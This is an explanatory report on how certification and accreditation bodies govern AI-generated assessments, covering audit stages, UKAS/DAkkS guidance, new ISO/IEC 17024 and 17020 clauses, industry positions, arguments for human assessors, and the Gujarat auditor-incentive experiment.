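# Human Oversight of AI-Generated Assessments in Certification

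## How certification works and where AI enters it

In certification, an organisation with no stake in the outcome examines a product, process, company or person and issues a certificate if it finds that a published set of requirements is met. The certificate is for people who cannot check for themselves. Certification, laboratory testing and inspection are all forms of conformity assessment, and the organisations that do this work are called conformity assessment bodies. Some of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, classify possible defects, draft reports and suggest whether a client meets a requirement. Accreditation bodies, which oversee conformity assessment bodies, accept this use of AI as long as people make the decision. How well people can check an AI system's output depends on how an assessment runs.

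### What a certificate claims and who stands behind it

An imaginary company of 120 people machines parts for industrial valves, and its customers want to see a certificate for ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, before they place orders. On the certificate, a certification body states that it examined how the company manages quality, at named sites and for named activities, and that the arrangements met the standard. It does not promise that every valve part is sound. Its auditors (the usual word for assessors of a management system) spent a few days on site, looked at a sample of the records and talked to some of the staff. Other certificates cover different things, such as a model of smoke alarm or the skills of one welder, and their claims differ accordingly.

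The valve maker pays the certification body, which gives customers a reason to be wary. Accreditation addresses this concern by having an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, assess the certification body. According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the assessment covers staff qualifications, training and experience, equipment and its calibration, quality assurance, and sampling practices. Accreditation bodies from different countries also evaluate one another, and those that pass recognise one another's work. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has run that arrangement in place of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*.

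Governments as well as customers rely on this chain. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) contains a model clause for laws, specifications and purchasing documents, requiring certificates to come from a body accredited by a signatory to the arrangement. Where a regulator adopts such wording, the valve maker may need the certificate to sell at all. Hardly anyone further along the chain repeats the audit. The customer reads the certificate, and the accreditation body studies how the certification body works and reviews some of its files, so a mistake the auditors make on site has a fair chance of going uncorrected.

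### One audit, stage by stage

ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for the field, has six names for the parts of an assessment: selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance.

During selection, the certification body prepares for the audit. It agrees with the valve maker which sites and activities the certificate will cover, picks auditors who understand machining and have no ties to the company, and plans which processes and records they will look at.

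Determination is the gathering of evidence, and it takes up most of the audit's hours. IAF (2024) described auditors as probing an organisation and measuring it against a set of requirements, using its documents, spreadsheets and software. A requirement is a statement of what the client must do or have. For example, ISO 9001 requires a company to calibrate or verify its measuring instruments at set intervals where the accuracy of a reading matters. Evidence is whatever the auditor can verify that bears on the requirement, such as the calibration register, the laboratory's certificate for micrometer 14, the sticker on the micrometer, or what the machinist says about it. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the requirement. If the calibration of micrometer 14 ran out in March and a machinist used it on customer parts in May, the finding is a nonconformity, which means the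 client does not meet the requirement. Certification bodies grade nonconformities by whether they cast doubt on the system as a whole. One overdue micrometer is probably minor, while two years without any calibration in the workshop would be major.

Next comes review, in which someone goes through the file to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, including whether the auditors covered the night shift and whether evidence supports each finding. (An assessor's examination of a single AI output is a smaller task, called a check.) Someone who took no part in the audit then makes the decision on whether the valve maker conforms. Attestation is the issuing of the certificate. Surveillance continues for as long as the certificate runs, normally three years with a visit each year, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the requirements.

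Review and decision rely on the information gathered during determination. A reviewer can notice when a finding in the file lacks evidence, but not when something was never examined, such as a micrometer that nobody picked up. The stage at which AI enters therefore matters a great deal, because an error in determination reaches the reviewer and the decision-maker as though it were a fact about the client.

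### What AI produces

Most of the outputs in the table come from *Quality Infrastructure Framework for the Digitalised World* (2026), in which TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, describes the tools the sector uses. The examples are invented.

| Stage | What AI produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Proposed schedules, auditor assignments and test plans | Two named auditors and three possible dates in June |
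| Determination | Extracted facts, translations, defect classifications, draft findings | "Micrometer 14: calibration due 3 March"; the label "crack" on an X-ray of a valve casting |
| Review | Lists of gaps and inconsistencies in the file | A note that no record covers the night shift |
| Decision | A proposed conclusion for a person to accept or reject | "Certify once the client has corrected two minor nonconformities" |
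| Attestation | Report text and certificate wording | A draft description of the activities covered |
| Surveillance | Alerts from sensors or records between visits | A warning that rejected parts have doubled since the last audit |

Some of these outputs are easier to check against the evidence than others. An assessor can check an extracted date by opening the register, but checking a defect classification takes more skill. In non-destructive testing (examining a part without damaging it), AI analyses X-ray, ultrasonic or visual data and marks likely defects. To confirm a label, a person must be able to read the image without the AI's help. TIC Council accepts this use provided the body has tested the algorithm, the model is explainable and a human has the final say.

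A draft finding combines a fact about the client with an interpretation of the standard, and either can be wrong. Quality Digest says of the interpretation that AI cannot tell whether a standard has been revised or withdrawn, and that it generates linguistically probable text even when that text is technically wrong. This applies to a general chatbot working from memory, but it is too sweeping for a system connected to an up-to-date catalogue of standards.

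In a small test published in *The International Journal of Conformity Assessment*, Uribe Polo (2025) put 40 questions about ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, to four AI tools and compared their answers with the consensus of a panel of accreditation experts. All four did well on questions about what the text states or implies, with 77.5% agreement in their responses. A version of ChatGPT that Uribe Polo had customised himself scored highest overall, helped by questions that called for reasoned judgement. The models are now old and the test involved no client, so the results give some idea of how well such tools read requirements but hardly any of how well they read evidence.

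Some products condense the material further into scores. Rosam (2024) wrote in *Use of AI in third-party certification processes* that "scoring profiles" make audit reports more insightful, though he has an interest in the matter as chief product officer at DeepFathom. A score that covers many requirements may help a client see where it is weak, but it is harder to trace back to a single item such as micrometer 14.

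Most of the difficulty comes from the AI conclusion, which is an AI system's statement that a requirement is or is not met, along with any evidence and reasons the system attaches. It has the same form as an auditor's finding and can look identical on the page. TIC Council holds that platforms for reading documents should support the auditor's judgement openly and should not fully automate certification conclusions.

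### Office work and assessment work

Whether a use of AI needs close control depends less on the task than on how the result is used. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin from UKAS and DAkkS, illustrates this with translation. If a certification body uses AI to translate an ordinary administrative email, few accreditation requirements apply. It must keep the contents confidential and stop staff from using the tool for other purposes. If it uses the same tool to translate technical documents used in determination, the translation becomes part of the evidence.

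Suppose the valve maker's calibration procedure is in Polish and the auditor reads only English. The original requires the company to calibrate micrometers "at least every twelve months", but the translation reads "about every twelve months". The auditor then records a nonconformity that does not exist. If the error were reversed, the auditor would pass a procedure that should fail. The same mistake in an email about hotel bookings would take only a phone call to fix.

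UKAS and DAkkS want a certification body to consider three things about an AI system: where in the process it is used, what type of system it is, including its training data and whether it goes on learning in use, and how much the body relies on it. Reliance ranges from purely administrative support through advice to handing over the decision itself, which both accreditation bodies rule out. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) describes a similar boundary in the newer international standards and drafts, where AI is critical whenever it affects any of the stages from selection to surveillance, or the acceptance of results.

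Scheduling shows that this boundary can be hard to draw. TIC Council lists it among the "routine workflow steps" that AI agents can organise, along with assigning experts and adapting test plans in response to findings. But choosing an auditor is part of selection, and an auditor who knows nothing of machining, or who used to work for the valve maker, can make every later step unreliable. Changing a test plan also changes what evidence is collected. Both uses are therefore critical by the criterion Anastasopoulos describes. Checkfirst, a company that sells scheduling software to certification bodies, seems to recognise the problem. According to Business Today's *AI agents are changing audit planning*, its software checks each proposed assignment against rules on qualifications and impartiality, and a human planner then approves it. Checkfirst has published no independently verified figures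 on time saved or errors avoided.

### How many bodies use AI

The most direct figures come from a survey by the Artificial Intelligence Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium, a group of accreditation and certification organisations. The American accreditation body ANAB discussed the results in *AI Adoption in Conformity Assessment*, on the blog of its parent organisation, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Of the bodies that responded, 21% were using AI and another 15% were developing it. The article compares the combined 36% with an 88% adoption rate in other industries, but the 88% refers to use, so 21% is the fairer comparison.

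Most of the use was in supporting functions such as communications, training, marketing and scheduling. ANSI reports that, among the bodies that use AI, 84% apply it to at least some supporting processes, 54% use it exclusively there, and "only 16%" apply it directly to conformity assessment. These figures are inconsistent as worded, because if 54% use AI only for support, the other 46% must also use it elsewhere. They would be consistent if the 16% are bodies that use AI *only* in assessment work. Then 54% would use it for support alone, 30% for both and 16% for assessment alone, with the first two groups making up the 84%.

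This reading is an inference from the arithmetic, but it raises the estimated share of all surveyed bodies that use AI in assessment itself from about 3% (16% of 21%), based on the article's wording, to nearly 10% (46% of 21%). Either way it is a minority, and the true share could be higher still, since the survey counts scheduling as support.

The results also call for caution because ANSI gives neither the number of respondents nor the date of the survey. *AIQI Consortium AI survey*, the invitation that the British Measurement and Testing Association passed on to its members, describes an anonymous ten-minute questionnaire open to bodies of every type and size. The respondents therefore selected themselves, and bodies interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. If 200 bodies had answered, the 16% would be seven organisations. The figures by type of technology are even less reliable: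 12% for machine learning, 12% for predictive analytics, 8% for large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and 4% for agents. Many respondents chose "other" and wrote in a brand name, so the 8% probably leaves out some chatbot users.

A survey of organisations can also miss what individuals do. Internal auditors, who examine the organisation that employs them, offer a comparison. Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (2026) reports findings by the research firm Gartner that 93% of audit leaders and auditors reported some use of AI, while 15% said their department had formal uses running routinely. Among 743 respondents, 60% used it for early planning, 60% for drafting issues, ratings or reports, and 30% for audit testing, the part of the work that produces the conclusions. Internal audit has no accreditation body over it, so these percentages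 may not apply to certification. Certification might well have a similar gap between personal and official use, and a certification body that truthfully reports no use of AI could still employ auditors who paste a client's procedures into a chatbot.

Accredited bodies may be holding back from using AI because they do not know what their accreditation body will accept. According to ANSI's account of the AIQI report, the lack of clear expectations is one cause of the low uptake of AI in assessment work. UKAS is still looking for organisations willing to share their experience for future case studies.

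### An audit with 200 requirements

Suppose the certification body has divided ISO 9001 and its own rules into 200 separate requirements, and an AI system checks the valve maker's documents against all of them before the auditors visit. Checklists of requirements like this are common. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certification bodies, uses one with its own applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The applicant fills in one column against the requirements, and the assessors complete the rest.

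In the invented case, the AI system fills in every row. For the requirement on measuring instruments, it enters "met", cites page 4 of the calibration procedure and the first sheet of the register, and adds a sentence of reasoning. The finished table holds 200 AI conclusions, with 180 requirements reported as met and 20 as not met.

An assessor now has to decide what to do with them. Some of the 20 reported nonconformities may be false alarms, where the valve maker does meet the requirement but the system perhaps never received the file containing the relevant record. Some of the 180 may be missed nonconformities, failures that the system reported as conforming. Micrometer 14 could be one of these, if its lapsed date is on the second sheet of the register. Nobody at the certification body knows yet how many errors of either kind there are. The valve maker will contest the false alarms, since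 each one takes up its time and might lose it the certificate. It has no such reason to contest a missed nonconformity, and may not know that there is one.

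## What accreditation rules let AI do

An accredited certification body may let an AI system fill in all 200 rows of the valve maker's table, but the rules restrict how the body then uses those rows. The fullest account of these restrictions is the joint bulletin that UKAS and DAkkS issued in March 2026. It is only guidance, and both accreditation bodies state that it creates no new requirements and that the standards they already assess against remain the authority. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) pairs it with a UKAS bulletin from June 2025, which goes through the standards clause by clause for quality and technical managers. The joint bulletin is for senior managers and anyone planning to adopt AI.

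### What the accreditation body wants to know

A certification body that adopts AI has to notify its accreditation body at the earliest opportunity. This falls under an existing duty to report significant changes to equipment, resources and procedures, which UKAS and DAkkS take to include AI. The accreditation body can then consider what the change affects and extend its own assessment if necessary. It is less clear whether the duty covers administrative uses. DAkkS's summary refers to AI in conformity assessment procedures, but a body can answer "purely administrative support" in its notification. A body that uses AI only to translate emails about hotel bookings probably has nothing to report.

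The notification covers the type of system, its place in the process and how much the body relies on it. To explain the type, the body describes what the tool does, what data it was trained on, what data it takes as input and how it computes its results. UKAS and DAkkS recommend using the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, a free standard that defines AI terms. The method of computation matters because people can follow written rules more easily than a deep learning model, and because a tool that keeps learning in use may need stricter validation for as long as it runs. In the valve maker's case, the certification body would report a language model, bought from a supplier, that reads PDFs and spreadsheets and compares them with 200 requirements. The body may have trouble describing the training data, which the supplier may not have disclosed.

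The tool belongs to the determination stage, since the auditors will use the rows as evidence or as a guide to it. The certification body then assesses how much it relies on the tool. Administrative support carries the least risk. Advisory use, which includes the 200 rows, calls for tool validation and for staff competent enough to notice errors. If the tool is used in an essential step of the assessment, the body also needs a process to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. UKAS and DAkkS rule out the highest level of reliance, delegating decisions to AI, under current frameworks, both for review and for the decision itself.

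In its notification, a certification body reports how much it intends its auditors to rely on the AI tool, which may differ from what they do in practice. Auditors who paste the tool's rows into the audit report rely on it far more heavily than auditors who open the calibration register behind each row and use the output as advice, but the notification would be the same in either case.

### Going through the clauses

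After describing the tool, the certification body checks each clause of the standard that governs its own accreditation to see whether it applies to the tool. These standards, known as Level 3 standards, mostly do not mention AI, so the body has to work out how their general requirements apply. If the valve maker's procedures go to an outside supplier's servers, the clauses on confidentiality and external providers apply. The body might then run the model on its own machines or make sure that the supplier cannot train on client files. Because the tool is part of the evaluation, the body must validate it like any other technical resource, and it may have to change its public description of how an assessment runs. It also needs to add to its competence criteria and training for auditors.

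UKAS and DAkkS acknowledge that the analysis is limited because Level 3 standards impose general obligations without technical specifications. A body that needs to know what accuracy or robustness to expect has to consult more specific technical standards. No clause sets a tolerable number of missed nonconformities among the 180 rows marked "met".

Sometimes the analysis turns up a clause that forbids the intended use altogether. UKAS and DAkkS give the example of a standard that assigns the certification decision to a competent person. A body accredited to that standard cannot let an autonomous system make the decision, however well the system performs.

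### Where the bar on AI decisions comes from

The joint bulletin cites no clause numbers for the prohibition. Because the bulletin cannot create requirements, the prohibition must be based on the standards themselves, specifically their use of the word "person".

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, is the clearest about requiring people. The body must assign at least one person to review the results of the evaluation (clause 7.5) and at least one person to make the decision (clause 7.6). Nobody who took part in the evaluation may do either. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs the valve maker's certificate, refers in clause 9.5.1 to the persons or committees that make certification decisions. They must be competent and must be different people from the auditors.

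ISO/IEC 17021-1 is less explicit about the review. Clause 9.5.2 requires an effective review before the decision and lists what it must establish, such as whether the audit team supplied enough information, but does not state that a person must carry it out. For management system certificates, the text therefore firmly supports the ban on AI making the decision, while the ban on AI doing the review depends more on how UKAS and DAkkS interpret the standard. The difference may matter little in practice, because a certification body that let software do the review would have to justify that choice to its accreditation body.

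Standards for certifying people, such as welders, work the same way. In the draft revision of ISO/IEC 17024 that ISO (2025) circulated, the certification body "shall not delegate" its decisions. The personnel who decide must be competent and must not have examined or trained the candidate. The draft defines personnel as individuals. An AI system is not an individual, so it cannot make these decisions. ISO (2026) kept this definition of personnel in the published edition.

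The older standards predate today's AI tools. Their wording on persons is mainly meant to separate the people who decide from the people who gathered the evidence, and the bar on AI is a by-product. The clauses are therefore firm about who decides but contain almost nothing on how that person should treat a conclusion that AI has already drafted.

### AI in the new editions

ISO has started to add explicit provisions on AI to the series. ISO/IEC 17024 has gone furthest. Clause 6.5 is new in the edition of March 2026, and in the ISO draft of February 2025 it applied to a body that uses AI in any part of the certification process. Such a body had to:

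- verify, manage and monitor the AI so that it produces the intended results;
- validate the outcomes with subject-matter experts;
- make sure its staff are competent to use and oversee the AI;
- provide human oversight;
- demonstrate that the use is valid, reliable and fair;
- disclose the AI to any applicant, candidate or certified person who interacts with it, and obtain their acknowledgement.

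Two further clauses on AI in the draft required the body to document how it handles risks to impartiality, such as bias, and to publish the context and extent of its AI use without being asked.

The draft allowed remote invigilation (supervision of an exam) by "an autonomous system". The published edition allows invigilation by artificial intelligence and drops the word "remote", so it seems to allow AI to supervise in-person exams too. ISO's (2026) summary of the published standard mentions monitoring and validating outcomes, human oversight and competence, which confirms the first four items on the list in substance, but it does not mention the other two. The duty to publish AI use is more doubtful, because Anastasopoulos omits it from his table of AI clauses in the final draft. A certification body should check all three against the published text before building a procedure on them.

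Clause 6.5 sets conditions for using AI but doesn't specify which tasks AI may not perform. The draft's definition of the certification process includes the certification decision, so the clause on its own would permit AI to make that decision under human oversight. The limit comes from separate clauses on who makes the decision. Anastasopoulos's webinar slides, *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons* (2026), summarize the combined effect of these clauses as "No AI-only decisions". The summary is fair, but the February 2025 draft contains no such sentence.

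The duty to validate outcomes with experts is ambiguous. It could mean that experts test the tool on a set of cases before the certification body relies on it, or that they check every outcome it produces. For a body that marks thousands of exam answers, checking every outcome would take far more work. ANAB's webinar page, *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, lists questions from the audience without the answers. Audience members asked twice how to document human oversight. Others asked whether experts must mark up each exam question or whether a note in the minutes is enough, and whether a body may use commercial tools that it has no part in training.

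Certification bodies have until March 2029 to move to the new edition. IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, has assessed new applicants against it since 1 September 2026 but lets the bodies it already accredits choose the 2012 edition until the end of this year. So for now, two bodies that certify the same kind of welder can face different rules on AI.

According to Anastasopoulos, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, covers AI under its requirements for controlling equipment and IT systems. The draft requires an inspection body to define when it will accept data derived from AI and to validate any non-standard method that uses AI. For an X-ray of a valve casting, this would mean deciding in advance when the AI's label "crack" counts as evidence.

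The revised ISO/IEC 17020 has also been published, on 27 March 2026 according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* and on 31 March according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, the international association for vehicle inspection, reports that the published edition has requirements for the use of AI and that its definition of inspection now explicitly combines measurement with professional judgement. Under that definition, an AI reading that nobody interprets might not count as an inspection. NATA, Australia's accreditation body, summarises the changes in *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) as expanded requirements for equipment, traceability, technology and data management. INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, lists formal control of data, IT and software.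 These summaries fit the draft's approach, but none shows whether the individual clauses on AI kept their wording.

The revision of ISO/IEC 17067, on certification schemes (the rules and procedures for certifying a particular kind of product or service), was still a draft in February 2026, and European Accreditation's announcement that spring covered only the other two standards. The draft covers fully automated assessment activities. Anastasopoulos reports that it treats those who design, deploy or operate the automated tools as indirectly performing conformity assessment, and that it recommends openness about adopting such tools. The drafters evidently expect some activities to involve no person. That is compatible with the prohibition in the joint bulletin only if those activities belong to determination, such as an automated test rig recording pressures, rather than to review or decision.

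### The industry's position

TIC Council, which represents the companies that do certification work, published a paper in February 2026. The paper's central term is "human-in-the-loop", which it defines as an arrangement where human "approval, input, or supervision is required at defined decision points" before a process can continue or anyone acts on its outputs. The "or" makes this definition broad enough that a single click of approval at a defined decision point would satisfy it.

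TIC Council separates oversight from accountability. Oversight means keeping a tool within its proper use by setting thresholds, watching for a decline in performance, examining unusual or high-risk cases, and overriding the tool when it goes wrong. It does not require someone to be present all the time, but does require a "meaningful ability to intervene". Accountability means being answerable for the outcome. It stays with the accredited organisation and its named decision-makers, however much of the process is automated and whoever supplied the software.

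A certification body can have an accountable person without adequate oversight. Naming the certification manager as accountable takes only a line in a procedure, while oversight takes hours of skilled work on every job. A body under pressure to cut costs could reduce that work and still name the manager as accountable. The valve maker's customers would then know who was responsible for a bad certificate, but they would still have received it.

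TIC Council would let validated tools handle low-risk, repeatable tasks within documented limits, with defined triggers for human intervention, and it wants stronger oversight where safety or law enforcement is at stake. It rules out fully automated conformity decisions given the current maturity of the technology and the sector, though it asks for frameworks that leave room for them later. Joint guidance from accreditation bodies also rules them out, but because of the current standards, so the two positions could diverge as tools improve.

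TIC Council also concedes that nobody has defined the threshold between permitted semi-automation and forbidden full automation. It wants its members to have a say in the definition and asks regulators to specify the minimum engagement and the decision points that count as sufficient human oversight. It is also working on technical guidance. Its members have a commercial stake in the definition, since automation would lower their costs and a requirement for accredited human experts protects their business.

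### Card payments, notified bodies and ANAB

More detailed rules exist outside accreditation. Companies that handle payment cards have to meet security standards, and qualified assessors check whether they do. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) gives guidelines for this work. Assessors may use AI to read policies, network diagrams, source code, system configurations and logs, to draft working papers, to schedule, transcribe and summarise remote interviews, and to suggest wording for the final report.

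The council's list of things AI should not do is more unusual. AI should not make the final judgement on whether *any individual requirement* is met, interpret complex requirements, authorise the release of findings, or carry out on-site inspections. The joint bulletin bars AI from making the judgements at review and decision, after the evidence has been collected, while the council extends the bar to the final judgement on each requirement. If the council's guidelines applied to the valve maker's 200 requirements, the AI system could propose "met" for instrument calibration, but an assessor would still have to make the final judgement.

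The council is also more specific about checks. Qualified people examine all AI output that goes into working papers. In the guidelines' example, a network engineer verifies a network diagram drawn by an AI model. For the final report, assessors compare AI-generated text with the raw assessment data. The people who test the output's accuracy must not have built the tool. Assessors may use AI only on types of evidence for which their company has tested and approved it. When a client uses its own AI tool to monitor compliance, the assessor cannot rely on the tool's results and must still take samples, examine evidence and hold interviews independently.

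Before using AI on a client's data, the assessor should explain which tasks the AI will perform, which models it uses, how people check its output and how the data will be transferred. The assessor should then obtain the client's consent. Clients can refuse, which gives them more say than they have under any of the accreditation texts.

In the European Union, notified bodies (organisations that governments designate to assess regulated products) must follow product law as well as accreditation standards. For example, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the personnel with overall responsibility for final review and certification decisions to be employees of the notified body, not external experts or subcontractors. Although this provision concerns employment rather than AI, it leaves no more room for an AI decision-maker than ISO/IEC 17065 does.

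Accreditation bodies' own assessors can use AI too. ANSI reports that ANAB has a policy on how its assessors may use AI tools during accreditation assessments, has started training them, and is exploring AI agents to support its accreditation work. The article does not give the policy's terms. Those terms matter because an accreditation assessor who samples a certification body's files may be the last person who could notice that the body's auditors have been copying AI conclusions. If the assessor also works from an AI summary, the same kind of error could go unnoticed at both levels.

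### The texts side by side

| Source | Permitted tasks | Required checks | Client disclosure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKAS and DAkkS | Administrative and advisory work | Tool validation, competent staff, a process against automation bias | Possibly a revised public description of the assessment | A person, at both review and decision |
| ISO, 2025 draft for certifying persons | Any part of the process, on conditions | Monitoring, expert validation of outcomes, human oversight | Public statement of AI use; acknowledgement from those who interact with it | Competent personnel who did not examine or train the candidate |
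| TIC Council | Automation of low-risk, validated tasks; support elsewhere | Oversight in proportion to risk, repeat validation at intervals | Processes and criteria that clients can have explained to them | The accredited organisation and its named decision-makers |
| PCI Security Standards Council | Reading documents, drafting, transcribing interviews | Qualified people check output; report text compared with raw data | Full declaration and prior consent | The assessor, on each requirement and the whole |

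The texts agree almost completely in the last column and differ most on disclosure. Some are stricter than others about checks, but none states how many of the 200 conclusions an assessor must check, how deep a check must go, or what error rate would make a tool unfit for use.

### An approval in eight seconds

Suppose the certification body sends the valve maker's file to a decision-maker, a qualified employee who took no part in the audit. The top of her screen shows the AI system's recommendation: "Certify once the client has corrected two minor nonconformities." She presses "approve" eight seconds later, and the software records her name and the time.

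On paper she has made the decision. She is competent and independent of the audit, and the AI system only advised her. This also meets TIC Council's definition of human-in-the-loop, because the process could not continue without her approval. Her name in the record establishes who is accountable.

The eight-second approval does less to satisfy requirements about the substance of a review. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the evidence to be judged sufficient before a certification decision, and nobody can do that for 200 conclusions in eight seconds. If nobody else has done so either, the certification body cannot show an effective review. It would also have trouble showing UKAS or DAkkS a working process against automation bias. The council's guidelines for card payments would rule out the approval most directly, because nobody compared the AI's text with the raw data.

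The eight-second approval alone proves little. A colleague may have spent the morning checking the file, found in the register that micrometer 14's calibration date had lapsed, and corrected the AI's table. If the decision-maker had read his notes beforehand, her quick approval would be ordinary office practice. A slow approval doesn't prove that she reviewed the evidence either, since she may have left the file open over lunch. The test is whether any competent person examined the evidence after the AI made its recommendation and before the body issued the certificate. If nobody did, the body has effectively delegated the decision to the AI.

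Most real cases probably fall between these two. A decision-maker might read the AI's summary, check five of the 200 rows, find them sound and approve the rest. She has exercised some judgement, but accreditation assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it was enough. For now, each certification body has to decide where in this middle range to set the threshold that TIC Council wants defined, and defend that decision at its next accreditation assessment.

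## Arguments for and against keeping human assessors

The ban on AI decisions comes largely from standards written to stop auditors from approving their own work, so it is weak evidence that people assess better than machines do. Only some of the other arguments for keeping human assessors would still hold if AI improved greatly.

### What a human assessor adds

If a certified valve part fails and injures someone, the customer and the regulator will want somebody to explain the certificate and bear the consequences. An AI system cannot pay damages or lose its qualification, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable. The accounting firm EY plans to use teams of AI agents in its audits but keeps its professionals "firmly responsible for judgment, professional skepticism and final conclusions". Better AI does not weaken this argument for human assessors, since a more accurate system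 is no easier to punish. But accountability alone does not require a person to do the assessing. A laboratory answers for the readings of its automatic test rigs although no employee repeats them, and a certification body could answer for an AI system in the same way. The argument also needs the premise that nobody should answer for a judgement they had no real chance to examine, which is plausible for the individual whose name goes on the file but less plausible for a company, which can buy insurance.

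A second argument for human assessors is that judging evidence requires understanding the purpose of each requirement, because the same evidence can be enough at one company and too little at another. Riveron, a consultancy that sells AI-supported audit work, gives an example from the testing of financial controls in *AI In Internal Audit And SOX*. If managers carried out a required step in a meeting but did not write it up, the missing paperwork does not mean that the control failed. An assessor has to know what the paperwork was for to distinguish this case from a real failure.

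Better AI weakens this argument more than the others. In Uribe Polo's small test, the tools already did well on what a standard states or implies, and a system with access to every published interpretation might know the purpose of a clause better than a tired auditor does. The argument still holds for context that nobody wrote down, which an AI system can take into account only if someone tells it. For example, the valve maker's night supervisor might test every micrometer against a reference block because he distrusts the register.

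Someone also has to check equipment, such as micrometers, in person. Many requirements concern what people do, and the records of it are sometimes false. A system that only reads documents cannot compare them with what happens in the workshop, however well it reasons. Cameras and sensors could narrow this gap. Rosam points out that IAF's rules on auditing technology already list drones, video cameras, wearable devices and AI, for use on site or remotely. But whoever holds a camera chooses what it shows, and in a remote audit that person may well work for the client. Rosam also claims that trained AI can detect habits and beliefs in a workforce that are too subtle for auditors to capture consistently, but he offers no measurements to support this.

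The client has its own interest in keeping a human assessor. A company that loses its certificate may lose its customers, so it needs a way to contest the result. To do that, it needs a stated reason it can challenge and someone who did not produce the result but has the power to change it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires appeals to be handled by people other than those who carried out the audit and made the decision.

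Better AI could help explain assessment decisions. A finding that cites page 4 of the calibration procedure is easier to dispute than an auditor's remark that the controls seemed weak. However, a language model's explanation does not always give the true cause of its answer. AI is less useful for deciding the appeal, because running the same model on the same files will probably reproduce the same mistake. A different system might catch the mistake, but a client who thinks software misunderstood its business may not accept another system's decision.

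Finally, human assessors may matter to the people who rely on certificates. The valve maker's customers accept its certificate because an independent expert examined the company. If they learned that no expert had done so, they might value it less even if it were equally accurate. But such beliefs can change. Hardly anyone asks whether a person or a machine counted the cells in a blood sample, because laboratories have long experience with the machines. AI assessment could earn similar trust if its error rates were shown to be low. The argument also depends on human experts deserving the trust they have.

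### Where human assessors fall short

Auditors can disagree about the same finding. One may grade the lapsed calibration of micrometer 14 as minor and another as major, so the valve maker's result can depend on which auditor it gets. Rosam lists consistency as a benefit of AI, because the same system applies the same process to every client. He concedes that this can make audits too rigid and cause them to miss what is particular to an organisation. Also, if an AI system misreads a clause, the mistake affects every client of the certification body, not just those of one auditor.

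Auditors are also expensive. Caseware, which makes software for financial auditors, has launched an agent that looks for gaps and inconsistencies across working papers, checklists and financial statements. According to Bacudo (2026), in *Caseware launches engagement review agent for auditors*, the audit team keeps control of decisions and approvals, and the company designed the agent to save three to four hours per engagement, which is a target rather than a measured result. If a certification body saved that much time on the valve maker's audit, it could give the auditors another half day on the shop floor, but competition on price would push it to charge less instead.

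The strongest point in favour of AI is coverage. Suppose the valve maker has 300 measuring instruments, three of them overdue for calibration, and the auditor checks 15 at random. She has about an 86% chance of missing all three. Software can check all 300 dates in the register in seconds. Companies already sell this kind of coverage for financial advice. In *AI file checking service delivered to all Simplybiz and threesixty customers* (2026), Fintel promised the advice firms that use its compliance services that AI would check every advice case from August, with human checks built in as standard. But software can check only what has been recorded. If the valve maker never entered a micrometer in the register, both the software and the auditor's sample would miss it, though she might notice it on a bench.

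Human assessors also depend on their clients for money, which may do more harm than inconsistency or cost. Researchers measured that harm in one case.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. The factory chose and paid the auditor, much as the valve maker chooses and pays its certification body. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed that arrangement for half of a group of factories and compared the results (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

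The old scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

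The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where.
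- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, which put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

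Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This showed how inaccurate the reports were in both groups. The first two rows of the table are for particles in chimney gas, where "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
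| Back-check particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

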